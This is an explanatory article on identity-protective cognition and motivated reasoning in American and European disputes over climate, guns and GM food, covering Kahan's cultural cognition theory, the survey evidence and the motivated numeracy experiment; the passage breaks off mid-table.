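# Identity-protective cognition and value-driven factual beliefs in moral and political disputes

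## How values and factual beliefs are connected

Identity-protective cognition is the tendency to accept or dismiss evidence depending on whether it fits the prevailing beliefs of one's own group. Psychologists, political scientists and legal scholars study it mainly to explain why Americans who want different policies on guns, climate or the death penalty usually also disagree about the effects of guns, carbon dioxide and executions. Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, developed the best-known version of the idea with various co-authors.

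Both the existence of these disagreements and their tendency to come in bundles need explaining. In *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, Kahan (2016) points out that whether humans are heating the planet and whether concealed handguns raise the crime rate are questions with no evidence in common. There is no logical reason why a person's answer to one should go with her answer to the other, yet among Americans the answers do go together. Kahan also reads polls from 2014 and 2015 as showing that Democrats and Republicans disagreed more about whether letting people carry concealed handguns raises or lowers the homicide rate, a factual question, than about voluntary prayer in public schools, which is close to a pure question of value.

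### One law, two kinds of disagreement

A dispute over whether a city should ban carrying concealed handguns in public has a factual part and an evaluative part. The factual part is whether the ban would raise or lower violent crime. It might lower crime by reducing the number of guns on the street, or raise it by leaving law-abiding people less able to defend themselves. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues asked participants to resolve this uncertainty in an experiment on reading data, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. The evaluative part is how much a given fall in crime is worth against the freedom to carry a gun, and whether people have a right to armed self-defence regardless of the ban's effect on crime.

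A little notation helps to keep the parts separate. Let D be the number of serious assaults a year that a resident expects the ban to prevent (negative if she expects it to cause some), w the importance she gives to preventing one, and L the importance she gives to the liberty the ban removes. She favours the ban if

w × D > L.

Two residents who agree that D is 50 can still vote differently because they weigh safety and liberty differently. They can also share w and L but vote differently because one thinks D is 50 and the other thinks it is −50. If L is large enough, no believable value of D will change the vote. Kahan and colleagues grant that even after researchers have established the basic facts, choosing what to do involves value judgments on which citizens will differ.

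On the ordinary picture of moral and political judgment, w and L come from a person's values, D comes from evidence, and she combines them to reach a verdict. She should then sometimes change her vote when she learns that her D was badly wrong. On the reversed picture, she starts with the verdict or her group's position, and her D shifts to support it. The two are hard to distinguish by surveying the city on a single day, because on both pictures the people who support the ban are the people who think it works.

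### Motivated reasoning

When people's values shape their factual beliefs, they are engaging in motivated reasoning, in which a wish to reach a certain conclusion, rather than a wish to be accurate, affects how they seek or weigh evidence. Most later researchers start from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which defines motivation very broadly as "any wish, desire, or preference that concerns the outcome of a given reasoning task" and divides it into accuracy goals and directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is. For instance, people in experiments who expected to have to justify their judgments to others let first impressions sway them less. Someone with a directional goal wants a particular answer, and that wish affects which memories she retrieves and which rules of inference she applies.

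Kunda used the term "motivated reasoning" for reasoning driven by either accuracy goals or directional goals. Most researchers now use it only when a directional goal is strong enough to dominate, as do Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*.

In Kunda's account, people try to justify the conclusion they want in a way that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they draw that conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. Her example is a student who wants to think she will do well academically. The student recalls past successes more readily than failures, works out a theory of why her personality suits academic work, and finds the result convincing, without noticing that she also knows enough to argue the opposite. If the evidence against her belief is strong enough, she will often give it up. Kunda did not pursue the idea here,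 but this limit suggests that people who are good at constructing plausible justifications might have more room to believe what they want.

Kunda also inherited an objection that has never fully disappeared. Critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning had an unmotivated explanation. People might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions were more plausible given what they already believed. Some theorists thought no experiment could settle the matter. Kunda replied that researchers had neglected the mechanisms by which motives work, and that studying them would lead to progress.

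### The incentive to agree with one's friends

Kunda's definition doesn't specify the motive. Identity-protective cognition is motivated reasoning whose goal is to keep beliefs that mark a person as a member in good standing of a group she values. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) explains why people would have that goal when judging whether the climate is warming, using an argument about incentives. The argument is set out below, with some additions from the later paper on numeracy.

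1. An ordinary person's beliefs about climate change have no noticeable effect on the climate. Neither do her purchases or her vote.
2. So a mistaken belief costs her nothing in floods or heat. She will face the same weather whatever she thinks.
3. Her beliefs do affect how the people around her treat her. A refinery worker in Oklahoma City who frets about warming may find his coworkers avoiding him, and so may an English professor in Boston who tells her colleagues that the scientific consensus is a hoax. The price can include trust, reputation and even economic opportunity.
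4. She depends on these people for material and emotional support. As far as her own interests go, she does best with the belief they share, true or not.
5. Finding out what that belief is takes ordinary social competence and no science.

If everyone is in this position, society will be slow to agree on facts that all its members need for sensible policy, but nobody can improve matters by changing her own mind. Kahan and his coauthors compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which herders each gain by putting another animal on a shared pasture and together ruin it. Kahan calls the individual's part in this perfectly rational.

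Kahan and colleagues offered this argument in 2012 as their best provisional understanding, in need of experimental testing. It has a gap between steps 3 and 4. The refinery worker's coworkers punish what he says, so he could avoid trouble by worrying in private and keeping quiet, or by repeating the local opinion without believing it. Researchers call it expressive responding when people give survey answers they don't believe to show support for their side. To get from a reason to talk like the group to a reason to think like it, the argument needs a psychological premise. Kahan and colleagues draw on earlier research for the premise that people unconsciously seek out and credit information that supports their self-defining values, partly to avoid the discomfort of inner conflict. That premise may well be right, but it is an empirical claim that the incentives alone do not establish.

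The argument also has a narrow scope, which popular accounts tend to omit. Kahan and colleagues say that the conditions for identity-protective cognition are rare and that very few factual questions become symbols of group membership. Americans do not divide into camps over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, whether phone radiation is a health risk, or whether a common currency works better than barter. On questions like these, people at every level of scientific ability mostly form beliefs close to what the best evidence supports, and the more able very likely come closer still. The questions that become symbols of group membership also vary by country. Gun regulation splits Americans by party, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that it is far less prominent and less polarized in many other countries.

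### The rival explanation

Many commentators would give a simpler explanation, that people dispute policy-relevant facts because they lack scientific knowledge or reasoning skill. Kahan calls this the science comprehension thesis. A more developed version draws on the psychological distinction between fast, intuitive judgment ("System 1") and slow, deliberate reasoning ("System 2"). According to this version, most people rely on intuition most of the time, and intuition responds readily to vivid dangers such as terrorism but slowly to remote, abstract ones such as a warming atmosphere.

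A defender of the thesis can accept that people copy their group's opinions, and treat the copying as another shortcut for those who cannot assess the evidence themselves. People with the most knowledge and skill should then need the shortcut least, so those in opposing camps should disagree less than other people do. Researchers often measure this skill as numeracy, the ability and disposition to reason correctly with quantitative information.

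Kahan's theory, by contrast, predicts that more numerate people use their skill selectively and so become more polarized on charged questions, a claim known as motivated numeracy. The reasoning is that highly numerate people face no less pressure from friends and colleagues than others do, and are better equipped to find support for the approved belief or to explain away an awkward result. Much of the research has focused on the most numerate people because the two theories disagree about them.

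### Measuring worldviews

To test any of this, researchers need to measure people's values without simply asking about the disputed facts. Party and ideology often work as measures. Kahan's group took a different one from anthropology, and Kahan traces its origins in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*.

Research on identity-protective cognition draws on the cultural theory of risk, which the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky set out in their 1982 book *Risk and Culture*. Douglas had classified ways of life along two dimensions, "group" and "grid". Group is how much people depend on one another rather than fend for themselves. Grid is how much rank, sex, age or lineage determines who may do what. She and Wildavsky argued that people notice dangers when doing so supports their own way of life and overlook other dangers.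 Their main example was the environment. Individualists value commerce and dismiss concerns about pollution because they can see that taking them seriously would lead to restrictions on commerce. People attached to hierarchy take these concerns as an accusation against the elites in charge. Egalitarians with a strong sense of solidarity already regard industry as a source of injustice, so they readily believe that it also causes dangerous pollution.

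Wildavsky's student Karl Dake turned the theory into survey questions in the early 1990s, with a separate scale for each worldview. This had the awkward result that one respondent could score high on both hierarchy and egalitarianism, in which case the theory makes no prediction about her. Kahan and his collaborators used two continuous scales instead, so that each person occupies a single point on a map:

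| Scale | A statement that raises the score | A statement that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy–egalitarianism | "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." | "Our society would be better off if the distribution of wealth was more equal." |
| Individualism–communitarianism | "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." | "It's society's responsibility to make sure everyone's basic needs are met." |

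In most American disputes over environmental and gun risks, hierarchical individualists oppose egalitarian communitarians. Researchers who use scales that measure these worldviews to study beliefs about risk call identity-protective cognition "cultural cognition", a term from Kahan and colleagues.

The statements are very American. Douglas herself complained of this, especially of how they portray hierarchy, and Kahan suspects that translating them directly would work poorly in Sweden or Brazil. In his 2016 essay, he treats worldview, party, religion and region all as imperfect indicators of a disposition that nobody observes directly, rather than treating worldview as the true cause and party as a false one. He would choose among the indicators by how well they predict.

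### Group standing and moral coherence

Douglas thought that perceptions of danger help a community enforce its moral rules, since the belief that innocent people are at risk helps turn the community against those who break them. Her theory therefore does not distinguish between two motives that later experimenters sometimes need to separate. One is the wish to keep one's standing in a group. The other is what psychologists call moral coherence, the tendency to adjust beliefs about consequences until they agree with a moral judgment already made.

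A woman who thinks it is simply wrong to carry a hidden gun in a city would be uncomfortable learning that banning the practice gets people killed, because she would then have to hold her principle knowing that people die because of it. It is easier for her to believe that the ban saves lives. She could have this motive even without friends, a party or anyone else who might disapprove. The refinery worker's motive, by contrast, depends on other people. If his coworkers all started worrying about climate change, his reason for doubting it would disappear.

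So beliefs that protect a person's standing in a group should shift when the group's views change, while beliefs that serve coherence should shift when the person's own moral judgment changes. Group views and personal moral judgments usually change together, because people learn much of their morality from their groups. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a related uncertainty about motivated reasoning in general. A coffee drinker who doubts a study linking coffee to ill health may be protecting her enjoyment or her idea of herself as a coffee drinker, and psychologists have not settled whether motivated reasoning always involves identity.

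### Three ways into Bayes' rule

To say that values distort a factual belief, one needs some idea of what an undistorted belief would look like. Researchers in this field generally use Bayes' rule, which describes how a person should revise a belief on receiving new evidence. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The prior odds express how probable the person thought the claim was before seeing the evidence. Odds of 2:1 in favour correspond to a probability of two in three. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 3 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio of 1/3 counts equally strongly against it, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is irrelevant to it.

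Values can influence factual beliefs through the prior, which is how likely a person thinks a claim is before seeing new evidence. Kahan imagines people reading a study with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of human-caused climate change. Daphne, a Democrat, starts at odds of 0.5:1 (33%) and moves to 1.5:1 (60%). Rita, a Republican, starts at 0.01:1 (1%) and moves to 0.03:1 (3%). Both treated the study identically, but Daphne now thinks humans are probably responsible, while Rita remains almost certain they are not. If Rita's prior came from her political upbringing, then values influenced her conclusion, even though she read the study properly. Formal models show that honest updating can leave people divided and even move their beliefs further apart.

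Values are more suspect when they influence the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule doesn't determine how a person arrives at this ratio, so she can apply the rule correctly to whatever figure suits her. Suppose two people start at even odds on a claim and read four equally strong studies, two with a ratio of 3 and two with a ratio of 1/3. A reader who weighs all four fairly ends at even odds. A reader who gives full weight to the studies she likes and a ratio of 1 to the rest ends at 9:1, or 90%, if she favors the claim, and at 10% if she opposes it. Researchers call evidence concordant when its correct reading suits the reader's political side and discordant when it goes against that side, and they look for this kind of difference in how people treat the two.

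Kahan considers reasoning politically motivated when the likelihood ratio a person assigns to evidence depends on whether accepting that evidence would align her with her group. He distinguishes this from confirmation bias, in which the ratio depends on what she already believed. The two are easy to confuse because group loyalty may also have produced her prior belief.

Values can also influence factual beliefs through the choice of sources. Few people can check a climate model, so most rely on what experts say, and the weight they give it depends on whether they accept the speaker as an expert. Kahan describes an experiment in which he, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed members of the public profiles of highly credentialed scientists, including an MIT meteorology professor who belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Half the participants read that the scientist thought a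 risk was high, and half that he thought it was low. Whether they rated him an expert depended heavily on whether his position matched the usual one among people who shared their worldview. This is a special case of distorting the likelihood ratio, since testimony gets a ratio of 1 when a person doesn't accept the speaker as an expert. But people also choose whom to read, so some evidence never enters the calculation. Distrust of a source can be sincere, which makes it hard to tell whether it is motivated.

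### Three claims

Writers on this subject often move between three claims as if they were one:

- **A.** Values or identity shift factual judgments.
- **B.** Greater reasoning skill enlarges that shift.
- **C.** Correcting a fact leaves the moral verdict largely in place.

Evidence that people's politics affect their factual beliefs does not show that the effect is stronger among more skilled reasoners. In the handgun case, politics could bias residents' estimates of the number of assaults prevented by the same amount whether or not the residents are numerate. The claim about skill presupposes that politics affect beliefs, but the evidence usually cited for it is a wider gap between the camps among the most skilled people. That gap could appear without any motive if skilled people had simply read more and formed firmer priors.

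C concerns what happens to the vote after someone corrects D. We can measure this with the pass-through, which is the change in a policy or moral attitude divided by the change in the corrected factual belief. If a correction moves people's estimate of the ban's effect by 20 points on a 100-point scale and their support for the ban by 2, the pass-through is 0.1. A resident who bent her estimate to suit her vote might produce a figure that low, but so might a resident whose estimate was merely out of date, who accepted the correction at once, and who thinks that carrying a gun is her right whatever it does to the crime rate.

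## Surveys of who believes what

In January 2010 a polling firm surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,540 American adults for Kahan and colleagues, who wanted to test the science comprehension thesis against cultural cognition. Respondents rated how much risk climate change poses to human health, safety or prosperity on a scale from 0 to 10, and answered six questions for each of the two worldview scales. They also took an eight-question test of basic science and a numeracy test of fourteen word problems.

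Most people did fairly well on the science questions. Sixty-eight per cent knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, and 72% knew that the Earth goes around the Sun. Some of the word problems were much harder. Only 12% could work out that a ball costs five cents if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Only 3% could work out that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 50% chance of having a tumour if the test flags nine of ten women with a tumour and nine of ninety without one. Kahan and colleagues combined the science questions and word problems into one score.

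People with higher scores for science literacy and numeracy worried very slightly less about climate change, with correlations of −0.05 and −0.09 respectively. They should have worried more if people play down climate change because they don't understand the science. Worldview mattered far more. People in the top half of both the hierarchy and individualism scales gave climate change an average risk rating of 3.15, compared with 7.4 among those in the bottom half of both. The first group also did slightly better on the tests, averaging 8.0 out of 14 on numeracy against 7.5 for the second.

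The more telling test was whether the gap between the camps narrowed as scores rose. It widened. Among egalitarian communitarians, concern went up a little with the combined score (a correlation of 0.08), and among hierarchical individualists it went down a little (−0.12). The regression that Kahan and colleagues published allows us to work out by how much the gap grew. Write S for the test score, H for hierarchy and I for individualism, all in standard deviations from the average. Then

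concern = −0.04S − 0.46H − 0.30I − 0.05HS − 0.02IS.

Setting H and I to 1 gives a fairly typical hierarchical individualist, and setting both to −1 gives a fairly typical egalitarian communitarian. The gap between the two is 1.52 + 0.14S standard deviations. That is about 4.7 points on the eleven-point scale for people one standard deviation below average on the tests, and about 5.6 points for people one standard deviation above average.

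The camps were nearly five points apart among low scorers on the tests, and roughly one point further apart among high scorers. Adding the two interaction terms raised the share of variance explained from 30% to 31%. This is good evidence against the view that science education would close the gap. It also supports claim B, that skill enlarges the effect of values, but the increase, while statistically significant, is small.

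Kahan and colleagues also asked about nuclear power, and the gap again widened, from about 1.5 points to 2.6. High scorers in both camps worried less than low scorers, but the drop was steeper among hierarchical individualists. If egalitarian communitarians had been using their numeracy to defend their side's suspicion of nuclear power, the most numerate of them should have been the most suspicious.

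A rating of risk is also not quite a factual belief. Two people can expect the same warming and floods and still disagree about how serious they are. Kahan and colleagues used the rating because such ratings correlate highly with more specific beliefs about the hazard.

### Beyond climate change

In *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2017) checked whether the widening appears on other subjects. They used the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of Americans. For each of six topics, they estimated how strongly agreement with the scientific evidence depended on politics and religion, and whether that dependence was stronger among people with more education. They measured education by highest qualification, by whether the person had taken science courses at both school and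 college, and by a science literacy test. Because they ran many tests, they discussed only results significant at the 1% level.

| Topic | The gap between liberals and conservatives widened with | The gap between religious liberals and fundamentalists widened with |
|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | qualifications, science courses, science literacy | qualifications, science literacy |
| The Big Bang | qualifications, science courses | qualifications, science courses |
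| Human evolution | qualifications, science courses, science literacy | qualifications, science courses |
| Climate change | science courses, science literacy | nothing |
| Nanotechnology | nothing | nothing |
| Genetically modified food | nothing | nothing |

The bottom two rows are as informative as the rest. People argued about genetically modified food at the time, but American parties and churches had not taken sides, and liberals and conservatives with more education were no further apart than those with less. This fits Kahan's view that only a few factual questions become markers of group membership. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, which Drummond and Fischhoff mention, that educated people are more likely to know which position their side has taken.

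Several of the survey's questions were poor measures of factual belief. Respondents could agree with the stem cell question only if they thought both that the research was worthwhile and that the government should pay for it. For the climate change question, respondents were told to assume that the climate was changing and then asked how concerned they were. Only 141 people were left in the climate analysis, so that row of the table deserves less confidence than the rows for evolution and the Big Bang, which draw on 2,058 people.

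People who scored higher on science literacy were, as its advocates hope, more likely on average to accept the Big Bang and human evolution. Average acceptance can rise with scores even as the gap between liberals and conservatives widens, if higher scores make a large difference among liberals and little or none among conservatives.

### Values without parties

In *One Nation, Two Realities* (2019), Morgan Marietta and David Barker trace disputes over facts to people's core values as well as to party leaders and the media. The disputes they cover include whether racism still determines who gets ahead, whether sexual orientation is innate, and whether gun control reduces violence. When they began running national surveys in 2013, they assumed, as political scientists often do, that people get their facts from their party, but they gave up that assumption.

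*Fact-checking can’t do much when people’s “dueling facts” are driven by values* (Nieman Lab, 2019) summarizes the results of five years of surveys. The best predictor of whether people thought racism was widespread and influential was how highly they ranked compassion as a public virtue, compared with virtues such as rugged individualism. This ranking was a better predictor than their party, ideology, choice of media or race. Like Drummond and Fischhoff, the researchers found that the link was stronger among people with more education.

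Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to believe that vaccines cause autism, so party loyalty can't explain the belief. Marietta and Barker had asked people which questions they tend to consider when judging a situation. Those who gave a high rank to whether someone was acting indecently or degrading something sacred were by far the most likely to think vaccines dangerous. A person who feels that injections defile the body could come to think them harmful without any group rewarding her for it, which is closer to moral coherence than to the refinery worker's fear of his colleagues. The survey isn't conclusive evidence for this explanation, since people who care about sanctity may also belong to congregations or parents' groups where distrust of vaccines is normal.

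The result on racism is harder to interpret, because the belief may have shaped the value. Someone who has seen a lot of discrimination might rank compassion highly as a result. Questions about values are also difficult to write without factual content. One of the six statements on Kahan's hierarchy scale is that discrimination against minorities is still a very serious problem. That is partly a claim about how much discrimination there is, so the scale will to some extent correlate with beliefs about racism automatically. Barker and Marietta (2020), in *Premise Disputes and Political Ideology*, go further and treat abstract descriptive beliefs as part of ideology, alongside core values. If they are right, some of what surveys record as values influencing factual beliefs is general factual beliefs influencing specific ones.

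### What is true and what scientists think

A conservative who tells a pollster that humans are not warming the planet might not know what climate scientists have concluded, or might know and reject it. The usual survey question can't distinguish between the two. Kahan (2015) argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that this has misled researchers about what the public knows.

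On a standard test question about evolution, religious Americans who otherwise know a lot of science often mark as false the statement that humans developed from earlier species. When researchers add the words "according to the theory of evolution" to the start of the statement, most of the difference between religious and non-religious people with good scientific knowledge disappears. The religious respondents already knew the theory, and the original question in effect measured whether they were the kind of person who believes it.

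Kahan wrote a climate test on the same principle, with statements about what climate scientists believe. When asked how much risk global warming poses, respondents divided sharply along a scale that combined party and ideology. But left and right did about equally well on the climate test, and people in both camps scored higher if they were better at science in general. Kahan concludes that culturally diverse citizens disagree little about what scientists know about the climate. Neither side knew all that much, and many people on both sides wrongly thought that scientists expect global warming to cause skin cancer.

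Kahan's explanation is that people reason about the climate for two purposes, to learn what science has found and to be the sort of person their group respects. Survey questions that mention scientists engage the first purpose, while questions that ask for the respondent's own belief engage the second. If he is right, the wide gap in the 2010 survey is partly a measure of group identity.

The same answers may also mean that a conservative understands what climate scientists believe and sincerely thinks they are wrong, perhaps because he regards them as a politically uniform profession. In that case he believes what he reports, and he differs from a liberal in how much he trusts the scientists. Expressive responding might also account for some of the answers. On any of these readings, teaching him what scientists have concluded won't change his answer, because he already knows. A gap that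 appears when people are asked what they believe, but not when they are asked what scientists believe, is still evidence for claim A, but it is poor evidence that anyone's values stopped them from learning.

### Would the verdict survive different facts?

A few researchers have asked people whether they would change their minds. The answers bear on claim C, that correcting a fact leaves people's moral judgments largely unchanged.

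The death penalty is the classic case. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 residents of Northern California, roughly six in ten of whom supported executions and three in ten of whom opposed them. Supporters commonly said that executions deter murder. But respondents generally knew little about the relevant facts, and said they would not change their position if their belief about deterrence proved wrong. They also tended to endorse every reason they were given that favoured their side. We would expect someone who had reached a position from a few convincing considerations to reject some of the others, so this pattern suggests that respondents took a position first and collected reasons afterwards, as moral coherence predicts.

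In the notation used earlier for the handgun ban, these respondents reported that no believable value of D would change their vote. This isn't irrational, since a retributivist who thinks murderers deserve to die doesn't need deterrence to justify executing them. But her readiness to believe in deterrence still needs explaining, because by her own account her vote doesn't depend on it.

In *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food in the United States*, Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016) surveyed a sample that matched the American population on age, gender and income. They found that 64% opposed genetic modification of food. Of these opponents, 71% agreed that it should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and how small the risks, and the researchers classified them as moral absolutists. The absolutists were more disgusted than other opponents by the idea of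 eating such food. Disgust predicted support for legal restrictions even after the researchers controlled for people's views of the risks and benefits. They concluded that arguments about safety would have little effect on many opponents.

Royzman, Cusimano and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* They argued that ordinary people oppose these foods because they think them unsafe and not very useful, so their opposition is about consequences. To answer the absolutism question as intended, respondents must imagine a product with huge benefits and trivial risks, and judge that product. Someone who is convinced that modified food causes cancer may find this impossible, or suspect a trick, and answer about the food she believes exists. She would count as an absolutist even if she would drop her objection once convinced that the food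 was safe.

The death penalty answers are open to the same doubt. "I would still support it" is easy to say, and can be a way of expressing how strongly one feels. People may also be bad at predicting how they would react to evidence they have never seen. Answers to such questions therefore show how people regard their own convictions, but are weak evidence of what would happen if someone corrected their factual beliefs.

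In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least but think they know the most*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) tested a representative sample of Americans on science and genetics and asked how well they understood genetically modified food. People with more extreme opposition to the food tended to score lower on the test and rate their own understanding higher. This pattern seems at first to support the science comprehension thesis. Samples from France and Germany gave similar results, as did questions about gene therapy, a medical use of the same kind of technology. The pattern did not appear in views on climate change.

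Together with Drummond and Fischhoff's results, this suggests that the science comprehension thesis might be right about some disputes and wrong about others. Strong views can go with ignorance on issues that no party has taken up, which is consistent with the thesis, but educated people are at least as divided as everyone else once the parties have taken sides. Even so, lessons in genetics might not win over the extreme opponents. People who already think they understand the subject have little reason to sit through a lesson, and their overconfidence might also explain why they tell pollsters that no evidence could change their minds.

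### Outside the United States

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from one country with two large parties. *A four-level model of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2025) analysed a survey of 5,306 people in ten European countries, conducted from June 2022 to February 2023. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted each of six statements attributed to scientists. Two were unwelcome to the right (humans are changing the climate, and upbringing explains most differences in behaviour between men and women), and two to the left (genetically modified crops are safe, and raising taxes on the rich reduces government revenue). The last two, about antibiotics and the expansion of the universe, were meant to be neutral.

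People further to the right trusted the climate statement less, with a raw correlation of −0.21. The association is clear, but left–right position accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Rekker then adjusted for how much each person trusted elite institutions, science as a whole and the particular field of research. The remaining effects were small. A person one standard deviation further right trusted the climate statement 0.12 standard deviations less and the gender statement 0.09 less, but trusted the statement on crops 0.05 more and the one on taxes 0.16 more. Left–right position made no difference to trust in the statement about antibiotics.

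Rekker takes this to show that left and right are about equally inclined to doubt science that conflicts with their ideology, and that the left's greater trust in science as a whole usually hides this tendency. However, the tax statement is a weak test of this. Most economists would dispute it as worded, so left-wing respondents had good reason to distrust it. Rekker's earlier article *The nature and origins of political polarization over science* gives a better American example of a mistake on the left. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe, wrongly, that the federal government spends more on defence than on health care.

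The pattern also varied within Europe. In Belgium, people on the right trusted science slightly more than people on the left, and a survey of 67 countries likewise found that the link between left–right position and trust in science differs in direction between countries. Beliefs about genetically modified food show that the content of a claim does little to determine which side accepts it. People on the right trusted its safety slightly more in Rekker's European data, but Yilmaz and Ståhl (2025) found in *Pro‐Science Beliefs* that liberals were more likely to believe it was safe in an American sample recruited online.

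*Understanding factual belief polarization* (Rekker and Harteveld, 2022) used a survey from the 2021 Dutch election, in which two radical right parties had questioned human responsibility for global warming in their manifestos. On average, voters who most opposed climate measures put the probability that humans are the main cause at 37%, while voters who most supported them put it at 91%. This gap is comparable to the one in the United States, where 43% of Republicans and 84% of Democrats accepted human-caused climate change in 2016.

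On other issues where Dutch voters disagree just as much about policy, their attitudes hardly predicted their factual beliefs. People who thought there were too many immigrants did give higher estimates of the immigrant population, but attitudes explained less than 3% of the variation in those estimates, compared with more than 36% for climate. For income inequality, attitudes explained less than 1%. Strong disagreement about policy therefore doesn't always come with disagreement about facts, even when the relevant fact is simple and most people get it wrong.

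Education widened the Dutch gap on climate, as it does in America, but most of that effect disappeared once Rekker and Harteveld accounted for political interest, dislike of opponents and some personal characteristics. The effects of political interest and dislike of opponents shrank less, which suggests that involvement in the dispute explains the gap better than reasoning ability does. On immigration, more educated people were if anything slightly less divided.

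### What better-informed people have heard

All of these surveys questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether people's factual beliefs shape their political judgments or the reverse. Dutch voters might doubt that humans cause warming because they dislike climate policy, or they might dislike the policy because of that doubt.

The widening of the gap with education has a similar problem, since better-informed people may simply have heard more from their own side. Suppose everyone starts at even odds on some claim, each argument either doubles or halves the odds, and everyone hears three arguments from their own side for every one from the other. A person who barely follows politics hears three arguments for the claim and one against, and ends at odds of 4:1, or 80%. A person who follows it closely hears nine for and three against, and ends at 64:1, or about 98%. Their counterparts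 in the other camp end at 20% and 2%. The gap has grown from 60 points to about 97, although everyone has weighed each argument fairly. They have made a mistake by not allowing for the slant of their sources, but people can make that mistake without wanting to reach any particular conclusion.

Drummond and Fischhoff also suggest that education may increase people's confidence faster than their knowledge, leading them to take more extreme positions. They cite earlier studies in which the gap between opposing groups also widened among people who merely thought they knew a lot about science. Skill at interpreting evidence to fit one's views can't easily explain that finding, because these people may not have had that skill.

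It is also unclear how robust the widening is when researchers measure reasoning directly rather than education. Yilmaz and Ståhl describe several recent studies that did not reproduce it, and a growing consensus that analytic thinking (the habit of checking a tempting first answer before accepting it) usually brings people closer to the scientific view or at least does not increase bias. In the first of their own two studies, with 470 Americans, more analytic conservatives were less likely to accept findings such as evolution and global warming if they placed little value on basing beliefs on evidence, and more likely to accept them if they placed a high value on it. The study's main result for science beliefs was that analytic thinking is more strongly linked to accepting science when people value being rational. Their second study, with 512 people, did not reproduce that result, so the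 finding about conservatives needs confirmation too. To test whether skilled reasoners treat unwelcome evidence differently, researchers have to give everyone the same evidence and vary which side it favours.

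## Experiments on reading data: motivated numeracy

In the spring of 2013, Kahan and colleagues showed 1,111 American adults the results of an invented study and asked what they meant. Participants could not have heard about the study from their own side, and the right answer depended only on four numbers. Later researchers have reused the task, usually with the same numbers, and it has become the standard test of motivated numeracy.

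Some participants read about a city government deciding whether to ban carrying concealed handguns. Researchers had supposedly compared cities that had recently enacted a ban with cities that had not, and counted how many in each group had more crime the next year and how many had less. One version of the results is below. Participants saw only the four counts, not the percentages.

| | Crime rose | Crime fell | Share of cities where crime rose |
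|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 223 of 298, or 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 107 of 128, or 83.6% |

In this version, the ban made a rise in crime less likely. Crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban, but it would have risen in 249 of them if it had risen as often as in the cities without one.

Most people who look at a table like this take one of two shortcuts. Some compare 223 with 75 and conclude that bans make crime go up. Crime did go up in most of the cities with a ban, but it went up even more often in the cities without one. Others compare 223 with 107 and conclude that bans lead to twice as many rises. But the table has more than twice as many cities with a ban as without, so more rises would be expected among them even if bans did nothing. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts give the wrong answer, so people who rely on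 them do worse than they would by guessing at random.

By the usual tests, the nine-point difference in the invented data is borderline statistically significant for groups of this size, and a statistician might reasonably not change her mind about gun bans because of it. But participants only had to say which conclusion the results supported, and that question has a right answer.

In a second version, the researchers swapped the column headings so that the same numbers showed the ban making crime more likely to rise. Two further versions replaced the gun ban with a new skin cream, and crime with a rash that got better or worse. Each participant saw one of the four versions. The table in which the ban reduced crime was concordant for liberal Democrats and discordant for conservative Republicans, and the other gun table was the reverse. The skin-cream tables gave a baseline for how well people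 could do the arithmetic when the question wasn't political.

### Why skill might widen the gap

The science comprehension thesis predicts a smaller gap between the parties among numerate people, but Kahan and colleagues predicted a larger one. On their account, everyone starts with an easy shortcut. If it gives a person the answer she wants, she stops. If it doesn't, she looks at the numbers again, and if she is numerate she finds the mistake. Since the shortcuts in this task are always wrong, people look again only when the correct answer is the one they want. Numeracy should therefore help a lot with concordant tables and hardly at all with discordant ones.

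An example with made-up figures shows how this could widen the gap. Let q be the chance that a person can solve the table if she works at it. Suppose she works at it 90% of the time when the shortcut gives an unwelcome answer, but only 30% of the time when it gives a welcome one, and that she otherwise goes with the shortcut and gets it wrong. Then

chance of reading a concordant table correctly = 0.9q

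chance of reading a discordant table correctly = 0.3q

and the gap between them is 0.6q. For someone with little numeracy (q = 0.2) the gap is 12 percentage points. For someone very numerate (q = 0.8) it is 48. The numerate person in this example is no more partisan than the other, and she is more accurate on both kinds of table. The gap is wider because she has more skill to use or leave unused.

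### Results by politics and numeracy

The task was hard. Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, and even among the more numerate half, only 48% were right about the skin cream. Among the most numerate tenth, who had answered at least seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly, 75% were right about the skin cream but only 57% were right about the gun ban.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream tables. On the gun tables it made a large one. Using a regression model, Kahan and colleagues estimated that among people with three numeracy questions right, those with a concordant table were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than those with a discordant table. Among people with seven right, the difference was 45 points. The model also gives the advantage of the more numerate group over the less numerate one on each table:

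| Reader | What the table showed | Advantage of seven right over three right, in points |
|---|---|---|
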